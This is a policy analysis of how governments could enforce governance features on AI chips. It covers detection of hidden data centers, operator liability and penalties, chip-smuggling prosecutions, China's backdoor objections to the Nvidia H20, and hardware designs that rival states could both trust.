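The limit would also rise as chips improve, because satellites detect cooling equipment, not computing power. Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous generation. If ordinary training saw a similar gain, a site with Rubin chips matching 10,000 H100s would need less than 2 megawatts, which would put it among the sites that Clymer's program missed. A hidden site with Huawei chips would be easier to find, because it would need about 20,000 Ascend 950s to match 10,000 H100s, and Tom's Hardware expects Huawei's very large systems to use a lot of power.

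People may be a better source than satellites. Baker and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and using national intelligence agencies. They say whistleblower programs and interviews are simple and have precedents. Their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. A site with 1,000 chips needs fewer staff than one with 100,000, so these methods also work less well at smaller sites.

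A single search for hidden data centers wouldn't be enough while uncertified chips were on sale. If Huawei sold them in a neighboring country, smugglers could supply new hidden sites at any time.

### Would chips and training runs move to states outside the rule?

A ban on chips without the features would reduce their makers' sales, which might persuade them to add the features. Huawei has little reason to respond now. It can sell its entire output in China, so losing 75,000 exports would cost it nothing if Chinese customers paid the same price. According to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*, Xu also said that China couldn't let others decide whether it got chips and should aim for complete self-sufficiency. A company with that aim would probably resist foreign conditions on its chip designs.

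The incentive would be stronger if Huawei had chips to spare. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, so a ban that blocked 300,000 exports would cost Huawei $6 billion in sales. As an illustration, Aarne and Petrie suppose that security hardware might add 5% to 10% to a chip's cost. At $1,000 to $2,000 a chip, adding it to those exports would cost between $300 million and $600 million, plus the cost of designing it. Most companies would pay that to keep $6 billion in sales.

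However, makers wouldn't have to add the features to every chip. When the United States limited the performance of chips sold to China, Nvidia designed weaker versions for that market (the A800, the H800 and later the H20) and kept selling the full versions elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese versions made up about 15% of Nvidia's sales while they were legal. Huawei could likewise sell chips with governance features abroad and chips without them at home. This would help importing states, but most of the world's unmonitored Chinese chips would remain in China.

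AI developers could also avoid monitoring by training their models in a country without the rule, on their own chips or on chips rented from an unlicensed cloud. China would be an obvious destination, but its chip shortage would make this difficult for now, because foreign customers would compete with Chinese companies for the same hardware. Software for Ascend chips is also less mature than Nvidia's, which would make moving harder.

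A small total supply doesn't rule out a large training run, though. Huawei says that clusters of about 100,000 chips have become standard for training some models, according to Boursorama. If each chip had half the computing power of an H100, such a cluster could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in three months at 40% of full speed, or 15 times the EU's threshold. A developer determined to leave might therefore need only one willing host with one large cluster.

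Cloud companies in other non-participating countries would mostly have to offer Nvidia chips. If the United States made governance features a condition of export, those chips would arrive with the features, and the exporter could keep checking their locations even if the host government did nothing. Operators could still disable other features, such as usage metering, without local penalty, but a cloud company that needed new chips every year or two would risk losing its supply by doing so.

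Which countries adopt a deployment rule matters more than how many do. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so a rule adopted by dozens of countries without the United States would leave most of that power uncovered and give developers an easy way around the rule. If the United States and the main countries that host its companies' data centers all joined, developers trying to avoid the rule would have far less computing power to choose from, much of it in China.

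## What would make data-center operators comply?

An operator in a participating state would weigh what it could gain from using chips without governance features against the chance that inspectors would catch it and the penalty. The government can change both the chance of getting caught and the penalty. Several companies often share one data center, so the government also has to decide which of them to punish.

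### Who is responsible?

Suppose inspectors find 500 AI chips with attestation switched off. A bank's leasing arm owns them, and a cloud company runs them in a hall it rents from a property company. A reseller has sold time on them to an AI developer. Each firm could plausibly blame another for the disabled attestation.

| Firm | Reason to make it liable | Reason not to |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | The state can seize the chips | It may have no say in how they run |
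| Building owner | It is easy to find and can cut a tenant's power | It can't see the firmware |
| Cloud provider | It installs the firmware and can fix a fault | It may have few assets of its own |
| Reseller | It knows the customer | It never touches the hardware |
| AI developer | It may gain most from avoiding monitoring | It usually doesn't know which chips it is using |

The main duty should fall on the company that administers the chips, for the same reason that the cloud provider should hold the licence. In colocation, that company is the tenant that installed the servers. The chip registry could name one responsible company for each serial number, which would reduce disputes after an inspection. Some customers rent whole servers and may be able to change the firmware. A provider could protect itself by requesting an attestation at the start and end of each rental. If a chip passed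 at the start and failed at the end, the customer would have to explain the failure.

The other firms would need narrower duties. American export law already applies to many of them. Even landlords that only host their tenants' GPUs can now face liability, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations*. General Prohibition 10, which BIS invoked against users of Huawei's chips, applies even to firms that store a chip, if they have knowledge of a violation. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes awareness that a violation is highly probable. A July 2025 settlement that cost an exporter $140 million was the first to rely on that part of the definition.

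A deployment rule could copy this split. The company named in the registry would be strictly liable, meaning that the authority wouldn't have to prove the company knew about the violation. A landlord, lender or reseller would be liable only if it knew of the violation or ignored obvious signs. The alternative is to make every firm liable for the whole penalty, as the US Superfund law does for the cost of cleaning up toxic waste. That guarantees that the government has someone to collect from, but under Superfund the companies have often spent years suing one another over how to divide the cost.

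Contracts would create much of the remaining pressure to comply. Greenberg Traurig advises landlords to make tenants promise to obey American chip rules, and to reserve the right to end the lease if they don't, preferably with the rest of the rent falling due at once. Without that last clause, a landlord would lose rent by evicting a violator.

### When would cheating pay?

Suppose an operator needs 10,000 chips. Chips with the features would cost $300 million, and it can buy featureless ones for $200 million. If the fine is twice the purchase value, it comes to $400 million. Cheating loses money on average if

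*p* × $400 million > $100 million,

where *p* is the chance that the authority catches the operator at some point while it is using the chips. So *p* has to exceed 25%. A 10% chance each year would be enough over three years, because it adds up to about 27%.

Other penalties lower the threshold. Suppose the site also holds 40,000 compliant chips, each earning a profit of $1 an hour. Losing the operating licence for a year would cost the operator another $350 million on those chips alone.

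| Penalty | Loss if caught | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of twice the purchase value | $400 million | 25% |
| Fine, and seizure of the featureless chips | $600 million | 17% |
| Fine, seizure and a year without a licence | $950 million | 11% |

An operator would probably save less than $100 million by avoiding the features themselves. If they added 10% to the cost of a $200 million order, the top of the range that Aarne and Petrie suppose, the operator would save only $20 million, and a 5% chance of detection would be enough to deter it.

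Customers who want to avoid monitoring are a bigger problem, because they might pay extra. If chips without the governance features rented for $1 an hour more than others, 10,000 of them would bring in an extra $263 million over three years. Adding the original $100 million saving, the operator would gain $363 million, and the fine alone would deter it only if the chance of detection exceeded 91%. If the operator also faced seizure and licence loss, the threshold would fall to 38%.

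The calculation also assumes that the operator can pay. A company with only $150 million in assets can't lose $400 million, so the threshold for the fine alone rises from 25% to 67%. The state could require a deposit or a parent-company guarantee before licensing an operator with few assets. The calculation doesn't apply to an operator working for a foreign government that wants a secret training run regardless of cost.

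### Raising the chance of detection

At a declared site, inspectors who sampled a few hundred chips would almost certainly find some of the 10,000 noncompliant ones. To cheat, an operator would have to hide those chips, fake their replies or corrupt the inspection, and the people working at the site would be the most likely to notice.

A signed declaration makes lying easier to punish, because prosecutors might struggle to prove who switched off a feature but can see who signed a false statement. Since 2002, American law has required the chief executives of listed companies to certify financial reports personally, and a willfully false certification can bring up to 20 years in prison. An executive who had to sign a quarterly chip inventory would have a similar reason to check its accuracy with engineers. But Morgan Lewis warns data centers not to take "false comfort" in customers' certifications,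 because a signature can't outweigh other evidence of a violation.

An independent audit checks the operator's declaration, but an auditor that the operator chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India. They randomly assigned pollution auditors to factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than others to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. A chip authority could do the same by charging every licensed site a fee to fund the audits and assigning the auditors itself.

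Whistleblowers could report violations that auditors miss. When a whistleblower's information leads to penalties above $1 million, the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of the money. At those rates, an engineer whose report led to a $400 million fine would receive $40 million to $120 million. If 20 employees knew about the hidden chips and each had a 2% chance of reporting them in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be about 33%, above the 25% threshold in the example. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced a bill in 2025 to create a similar reward for reporting export violations. Foreign employees should be eligible for the reward too, since a contractor in Malaysia may know more about a site than anyone at its headquarters.

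### What penalties does American law allow?

For each violation of export-control law, the U.S. Code allows a civil fine of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments have raised the fixed amount to $374,474, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026* (2026) reports that the government canceled that year's adjustment for all civil penalties, so the amount did not change. Willful violations are crimes punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

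For large chip orders, the fine of twice the order's value matters most. On a $200 million purchase, that is the $400 million fine in the example, while the maximum criminal fine of $1 million would be trivial. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §4819*, the Commerce Department can also revoke licences and bar convicted people from exporting for up to ten years, and courts must order them to forfeit property they used in the crime or gained from it.

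David Peters, who leads enforcement at BIS, considers the fines too low. The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* reports that he called a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, the legal maximum. Because the maximum is twice the value of the illegal sales, those sales were worth about $126 million. BIS also fined Exyte Management $1.5 million for failing to prevent transfers within a foreign country to blacklisted companies. A deployment rule would give data-center landlords a fairly similar duty.

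A bill in Congress, *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, would raise the maximum fine to $1.2 million or four times the transaction value. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 44 to 0 in April 2026, according to WTFVote's *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*. In the example, a fine of four times the value would halve the chance of detection needed to deter violations, from 25% to 12.5%.

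An operator in Texas that switched off a governance feature would face none of these penalties, because it would have exported nothing. Congress would have to write penalties into a deployment law. It could base the fine on the computing power of the chips without governance features instead of their price, so that an operator couldn't shrink the fine by buying smuggled chips cheaply or understating an invoice.

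### Seizure, closure and loss of supply

Seizing noncompliant chips works even against a company that can't pay a fine. The state could refit the chips with governance features and sell them, or destroy those it couldn't refit. Seizure is more complicated when the chips belong to a leasing company that did nothing wrong. If the state always spared such owners, operators who meant to break the rules would lease their chips to avoid seizure. The state could instead return the chips on condition that the owner has them refitted or scrapped under supervision.

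Losing its operating licence or grid connection would hurt an operator more, but it would also hurt customers who had done nothing wrong. A hospital's records, for example, may be in the same data center as an AI company's training run. Operators would also soon stop fearing a penalty that was too drastic to use. The authority would do better to disconnect the noncompliant racks first, then the hall, and the whole site only if the operator refused to let inspectors in.

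An operator that replaces its chips every few years also has to worry about future supply. BIS uses the threat of losing that supply in its November rule on remote access. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS hasn't said what would happen to a data center that applied for a licence but didn't receive one within the 90-day window.

### Lenders, insurers and chip vendors

Many cloud companies buy accelerators with borrowed money. CoreWeave, for example, has borrowed billions of dollars against its Nvidia chips. Under a deployment rule, a chip that failed attestation would be worth much less, because nobody in a participating state could legally rent it out. A lender would have good reason to ask for regular attestation reports and to call in the loan if the borrower stopped providing them. Greenberg Traurig says investors, lenders and major tenants increasingly expect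 documented compliance for sites that host GPUs.

Lenders also face legal risk of their own, since General Prohibition 10 covers financing. In November 2026 the Commerce Department blacklisted Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that had lent money to the cloud company Megaspeed. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had pledged its entire business as collateral, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Alibaba calls the listing a mistake and says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

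Insurers have less influence. They could refuse to cover unregistered chips, and they already send engineers to large sites to assess fire risk. But the law should forbid insurance that pays an operator's fines, because it would defeat the purpose of the fines.

Chip vendors can act fastest. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list the following month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The department didn't blacklist Megaspeed until about 17 months later. But Nvidia acted only after the department's request, and by then Megaspeed had bought about $4.6 billion of its equipment. A vendor loses revenue when it cuts off a customer, so a state shouldn't rely on vendors to start investigations. The state could require vendors to stop sales and software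 support once the authority finds a violation. Vendors of Huawei's chips would presumably ignore that order outside participating states.

### What has enforcement on AI chips achieved so far?

The main American prosecutions have targeted people who smuggled chips, not data centers that ran them. In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports involving at least $160 million of Nvidia H100s and H200s, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The local US attorney called it the first conviction in an AI diversion case and said Hao Global had "virtually no assets or resources", according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). More than $50 million in transfers from China had helped pay for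 the chips.

The government could not have collected a large fine from such a company, but it seized over $50 million in chips and cash across the wider investigation. Prosecutors charged two other men, alleging that workers for one replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company and that the other discussed inventing a story to get detained goods released.

The Super Micro case is much larger. In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 as a front for Chinese buyers. About $510 million of those servers allegedly went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. The defendants are a Super Micro co-founder who sat on its board, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. Super Micro is not a defendant.

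The alleged use of dummy servers is the part of the case most relevant to a deployment rule. The defendants allegedly staged thousands of dummy servers in a rented warehouse for Super Micro's August 2025 audit, and reused some for a later Commerce Department inspection. Security cameras recorded the broker, Ting-Wei Sun, and another man using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and his trial was due to begin on November 2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The manager is a fugitive.

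These cases don't reveal the chance of detection, because nobody knows how many smugglers got away. The estimate that smuggled Nvidia chips supply 22% of China's AI computing power suggests that the chance has been low. Punishment has also been slow. The alleged Super Micro scheme began around October 2023, prosecutors filed charges in March 2026, and a judge will sentence Sun in September 2027. A dishonest operator could earn back the price of its chips in that time.

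Taiwan has indicted nine people over smuggled Nvidia B300s. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer* reports that Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained of limited cooperation from Super Micro in its investigation, which the company disputes. A data-center licence could make cooperation a condition of staying open, giving investigators leverage they don't have over a foreign supplier.

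### Megaspeed and the limits of export enforcement

Megaspeed is the closest case to a data-center enforcement problem. American authorities began investigating in 2024 whether it was diverting chips to China. It rented much of its Nvidia equipment to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors hadn't charged it when the Commerce Department blacklisted it.

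*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the Justice Department took over. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia influenced the investigation. Whatever they find, an agency that both promotes and polices chip exports is open to that suspicion, so a different body should inspect data centers.

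The blacklisting mostly affects what Megaspeed can buy next. Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal* suggests that the company may struggle to replace or add equipment. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued that the Commerce Department left a gap by omitting a designation that extends a listing to foreign-made chips. Other worldwide rules already cover the most advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. Neither argument concerns the thousands of chips already in Megaspeed's racks. Under a deployment rule, the host country could have demanded attestations from those chips in 2024 and suspended the licence if it received none.

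BIS is small for the work it already has. Its budget was about $191 million in fiscal 2025, and Congress raised it to about $235 million for 2026. Megaspeed alone bought equipment worth nearly 20 times the 2026 budget. In 2025 BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Routine data-center inspections would need their own staff, which operators could pay for through fees, as American nuclear plants pay for most of their regulator's budget. An annual fee of $20 a chip, less than 0.1% of an H100's price, would raise $100 million from 5 million chips.

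### Drone Remote ID

US drone rules already place duties on both manufacturers and users. The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) Remote ID rule, published in January 2021, requires most drones to broadcast an identity number, their position and the position of the pilot's controls. Manufacturers had to build in this function from September 2022, and pilots had to use it from September 2023. Pilots with older drones could attach a broadcast module or fly only at approved sites. A rule for AI chips could similarly let data-center operators use chips with the governance features built in, add the features later, or accept monitoring at a licensed site instead.

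The duty on pilots covered drones that the duty on makers could not, including those sold before 2022. But modules were scarce at first and the FAA had approved few flying sites, so the agency held off penalizing pilots until March 2024. A chip authority should expect the same problem if it orders owners to refit old accelerators before enough equipment exists.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed Remote ID in June 2024. It found that police forces knew little about the system or how to use it in investigations. An officer could pick up a drone's identity number but needed the FAA's records to learn who owned the drone, and the FAA had no timetable for giving police direct access to them. The audit focused more on whether anyone could use the signals than on how many pilots were sending them. Pilots who break the rule can face fines or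 lose their certificates, but only if someone is monitoring the signals and can look up the number.

Data centers should be easier to police than drones, because there are far fewer of them and they stay in one place. But the same weakness could appear if utility staff, customs officers and local inspectors couldn't check the chip registry themselves. Remote ID's requirements for manufacturers also exempt drones made for the US government, and a chip rule would probably contain a similar exemption.

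### When the state is the operator

Governments run some data centers themselves and rent space in others for secret work. They would probably exempt military and intelligence sites from these rules. Few military leaders would allow civilian inspectors or chips that report their location into a classified facility. The European Union's AI Act similarly exempts AI systems used only for military, defense or national-security purposes.

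Private operators would also be tempted to abuse exemptions. American cloud companies already run separate facilities for classified government work, and one of them could falsely claim that a hall of chips without governance features served a classified customer. The authority needs at least one official with the security clearance to check such claims, and each exemption should cover specific chips, listed by serial number, instead of a whole company or site.

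Where the rule does apply to a public body, fines won't work well. A ministry that pays a fine to the treasury moves public money between accounts, and prosecutors who answer to the same government are unlikely to bring the case. An outside body can enforce the rule better. In 1992 the US Congress let states fine federal facilities for breaking hazardous-waste laws, after the Supreme Court ruled that the federal government was immune. For chips, a legislature could give an independent auditor access to public data centers and make ministers explain any failure in public, or it could withhold money for new chips until the agency fixes the old ones.

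In an international agreement, other states would have to enforce the rules, so they would need to know the size of each state's exemption. Nuclear safeguards offer a model. A state under full inspection may withdraw nuclear material for a permitted military use, such as submarine reactors, but it must keep the International Atomic Energy Agency informed of the total quantity, and inspections resume when the material returns to civilian use. A chip agreement could likewise require each state to declare the combined computing power of its exempt chips, keep that total under a cap and log every chip that enters or leaves the exempt stock. Certified plants' shipping records would help other states check the declaration, but states with uncertified plants could understate their stocks much more easily.

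The cap on exempt chips would have to be low. If a state with chips equal to a million H100s exempted 10% of them, inspectors could not check 100,000. At 40% of full speed, those chips could perform about 10²⁶ operations in a month, which is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If that was too much, the agreement could allow limited visits to exempt sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government can cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers before inspectors enter. Chip inspectors might be able to count racks and read a power meter under those conditions.

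Any penalty would also have to come from the other members. They could stop selling AI chips to a state that exceeded its cap, or raise their own caps in response. Losing supply would worry a government that imports its chips, but would do little to the United States, whose companies design most of them. The threat that other members would raise their caps might restrain the United States more.

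## Why might states refuse the features or require incompatible ones?

Other states cannot punish a government for breaking a chip agreement it never joined, and some governments have good reasons to stay out. A feature that lets an outsider check or stop a chip gives the outsider some power over everyone who depends on the chip. China raised this objection in 2025, before any American law had required such a feature.

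### The H20 affair

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for Chinese customers, limiting its performance to comply with American export rules at the time. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor security risks". A backdoor is a hidden way around a system's normal controls.

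The regulator drew its argument largely from American sources. Its statement, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, said that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to have "tracking and location" features, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely were already mature. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) reports that the statement also cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and interprets the remark about lawmakers as a reference to the Chip Security Act.

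The regulator didn't name the experts or describe any technical finding of its own. When lawmakers introduced the Act in May 2025, they said the technology to carry it out existed, according to Newsroom America. China may therefore have based part of its case against the chip on a claim meant to reassure Congress.

Nvidia denied the accusation, saying in a statement published by Fortune (2025) that its chips have no backdoors that "would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". Bloomberg reported in August that Chinese authorities had still urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, and Nvidia soon told some suppliers to pause production. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025. In September, according to the Financial Times, the same regulator told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D,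 another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centers followed in November.

The dispute then moved to a better chip, Nvidia's H200. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and in January the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case. One condition was that a third party test the chips in the United States, which gave suspicious buyers another reason to fear tampering. Beijing held up imports for months. In July, Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?* that Beijing was preparing to allow limited purchases to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", although analysts said it still aimed for self-sufficiency.

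ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200 deliveries in August under case-by-case import licences. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that each company had American permission to buy up to about 100,000 chips, but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. By November several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, and around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On November 17 Nvidia said, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the previous quarter.

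It's hard to tell how much the fear of backdoors mattered. A government that believed Nvidia could switch off its chips would be unlikely to let two of its largest internet companies install them, though it might accept the risk in private companies but not in government offices. China also wanted to build up its own chipmakers. The Financial Times reported that officials had taken offence when Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. A government can raise the backdoor objection for any of these reasons, so a deployment rule needs an answer that would satisfy a government that sincerely fears backdoors.

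### A lever over other states' computing

Two Chinese scholars, Yao Xu and Li Chenyao, set out the broader political objection in Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). They respond to a draft American rule, withdrawn in March 2026, that would have set tougher conditions for larger purchases of AI chips. They argue that if even small purchases required location checks, American regulators could trace the servers of research institutes in Europe and Asia. Regular American inspections would go further, they say, and Washington would treat data centers in host countries as an "enclave".

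Some Americans share part of this concern. Yao and Li quote Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, who feared that the draft's worldwide scope meant the government wanted leverage in negotiations with allies. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares chip features with the F-35 fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the jet or backed away from it, partly because they feared American control through its software.

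The United States already has leverage over any country that needs a steady supply of Nvidia chips. A location check would add information, such as which data center to cut off. An operating licence would add much more leverage, because whoever issues it could stop chips the country had already bought. Governments that object to "tracking" and "kill switches" in one phrase, as the Chinese regulator did, treat the two as a single threat.

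Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that it rules out the more dangerous kind of feature. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, published by an advocacy group that backs the bill, says the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The clause it quotes only bars reading the Act as requiring mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing. The government therefore couldn't use the Act to demand a kill switch, but the clause doesn't stop a chip designer from adding one or Congress from requiring one later. According to CSIS, an earlier draft would also have had officials study "functionality throttling" for a second phase.

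CAIS Action Fund also says that companies would receive the location data and would alert the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But the June 2026 text would let the Commerce Department keep its own record of each covered chip's location and user. A foreign government would be unwise to rely on that assurance, and in any case it is concerned with what the chip can do, because American law can change after the chip arrives.

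### An access path that someone else could use

Even a government that trusted Washington might worry that others could exploit the feature. CSIS reports that critics warn a chip that "calls home" gives attackers a new route for surveillance or sabotage. CSIS also cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s and would have held spare keys to. Foreign companies marketed alternatives, and the government dropped the project.

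A Greek case is better evidence of the security risk. In 2004 and 2005, intruders took over the wiretapping functions built into Vodafone Greece's network for lawful use by the police. They listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. Vodafone hadn't been using the functions at the time.

CAIS Action Fund argues that location checks differ from the Clipper chip, which needed new hardware and existed to let officials read messages. It says a location check could be a software update that uses the signing functions chips already have, and would reveal a chip's position to within about 50 miles without giving access to models or data. This argument is good for location checks but poor for operating licences, because an attacker who took over the licence server could stop every chip that depended on it.

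Some data centers also keep their machines off outside networks for security. CAIS Action Fund points out that the Chip Security Act would let these data centers use audits or company certifications instead. Under a deployment rule, however, inspectors would have to test the features on site and take away only the results.

### Costs and rival suppliers

Location checks would be cheap for a large chip company but could be expensive for a small one. At the top of the published range, landmark servers would cost $12.5 million a year. That is $2.50 a chip for a company that sells 5 million chips a year, but $1,250 a chip for a start-up that sells 10,000. Participating states could avoid this disparity by running one network for everyone and charging by the chip. Hardware changes would be a heavier burden. CSIS says major design changes usually take two to three years, and that designing a leading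 AI chip on a 5-nanometer process costs more than $500 million.

CSIS also thinks buyers in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe might turn to suppliers that seem more neutral, including European and Israeli companies. CAIS Action Fund expects the opposite, arguing that without a way to verify where chips are, Washington must either tolerate smuggling or block sales to countries where it is likely, which pushes those countries to Chinese suppliers. Neither side offers sales data. Huawei, the largest alternative supplier, has few chips to spare for export, so for now it couldn't take many of Nvidia's customers.

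The objection about rival suppliers is strongest against an export mandate, which burdens only American chips. A deployment rule would apply to every supplier, so a French or Israeli company couldn't win customers in a participating state by leaving the features out. It could still do so in other countries.

### When one bloc requires what another forbids

China doesn't appear to have published a rule that specifically bans tracking features, and the H20 summons relied on general security laws. But if one group of states admitted only chips that responded to location checks, and China barred chips that a foreign party could track, no chip could be lawful in both places without some adjustment. Nvidia is already close to this problem because its Fleet Intelligence requirement for neoclouds outside the United States would, on its face, include Chinese ones, whose regulator has objected to tracking.

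A vendor that wanted to sell in both blocs would have several options:

| Option | Where features are compulsory | Where foreign tracking is illegal | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip, with the feature turned off in firmware for some buyers | Lawful while it is on | Doubtful, since an update could turn it on again | Neither side can be sure of the setting |
| One chip, with a fuse that disables the feature permanently | Lawful if the fuse is intact | Lawful if the government can check the fuse | Smugglers would want the disabled version |
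| Two designs | Lawful | Lawful | Up to $500 million for the second design |
| One chip that answers only to a verifier chosen by the host state | Lawful if the bloc accepts that verifier | Lawful if the ban concerns only foreign control | Requires the blocs to recognize each other's checks |
| Leave one market | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Lost sales |

The cost per chip of a second design depends on the size of the market. A $500 million design adds $500 to the cost of each chip if a million are made, but $5,000 if only 100,000 are. A variant of an existing design should cost much less than $500 million.

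Letting the host state choose the verifier looks like the most promising option, because a government like China's probably objects most to a verifier it didn't choose. China might well want to know where accelerators on its own territory are, provided that it receives the answers. But the United States would then have to trust a Chinese server's reports about Chinese data centers, which wouldn't help it find smuggled chips. The option would suit countries that trust each other's regulators reasonably well, such as Malaysia and Japan.

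Data centers in a third country would face conflicting rules if they served customers from both blocs. Suppose a Malaysian cloud company earns $60 million a year from customers whose governments let them rent only chips with the features, and $40 million from Chinese customers whose government forbids them to use such chips. It could keep both groups by filling one hall with Nvidia chips and another with Huawei chips. It would then need separate engineers and spare parts for each hall, and it couldn't move work to the other hall when one was full.

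American pressure makes the two-hall arrangement risky. The Commerce Department's guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips could expose the Malaysian company to penalties, and Nvidia could stop supplying it. The United Arab Emirates accepted American conditions that included removing Huawei equipment, according to Fudan University. Nvidia has also reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). The Malaysian company would meet that condition because it earns 60% of its revenue outside China, but a company that earned only 40% there would have to give up customers or find another supplier.

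The blocs' rules may not clash over Chinese customers abroad if each bloc applies its rule only in its own territory. China's terms for the H200 suggest that it might limit its rule this way, since it let its companies hold far more of the chips abroad than at home.

### Designs that rivals could both trust

Aarne and Petrie consider how rival states might accept the same hardware. The cheapest way is to open an existing design to international review. Public projects such as OpenTitan, a security chip whose design anyone can read, offer a starting point. Commercial designs are less suitable because their makers often mix the security parts with other proprietary systems.

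Reading a design may not reveal a subtle weakness. Aarne and Petrie cite the long-running suspicion that the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, weakened two encryption standards. They think a suspicious state might insist on a new joint design in which engineers from each side justify every choice to the others. That would be slower, and they don't estimate how long it would take. Physical protection is the least certain part because the science is less established than cryptography and mathematical proof helps less.

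If the blocs couldn't work together at all, each could supply its own security processor. Both would process everything, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A secret instruction that worked on one processor wouldn't work on the other. Countries outside the blocs could also trust the chip, as long as they didn't expect the blocs to collude.

Aarne and Petrie suggest, as an illustration, that duplicating the security hardware might raise its cost from 5% of the chip's cost to 10%. That would add $1,250 to a $25,000 chip, or $1.25 billion for every million chips. The arrangement also needs an enclosure that both sides trust to protect the circuit that compares the two outputs. They propose putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's, but leave the details of combining the processors to others.

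The matching rule prevents either bloc from secretly permitting something, but it also lets either bloc stop the chip by making its own processor give a wrong answer. A country afraid of an American shut-off switch would be exposed to a Chinese one as well. The processors could also disagree by mistake. If each pair did so once in 100 years of operation, a million chips would have about 10,000 false lockdowns a year.

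States could avoid shut-off switches by agreeing to use the hardware only for verification. The chip would sign statements about its location or its work, but it would contain nothing that could slow it or shut it down. A government would lose the ability to disable stolen chips and would have to rely on registries, inspectors and penalties instead. An owner could also stop providing the signed statements. Aarne and Petrie note that a state might let some of its chips "go missing" and use them in a secret data center while denying that it knew where they were.

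Proving that a chip has no shut-off switch would also be hard, and a maker that can send new firmware might be able to add one later. The importing state could require its own signature as well as the maker's before any update takes effect. But it could then block an urgent security fix, so the agreement would need a fallback for such disputes.

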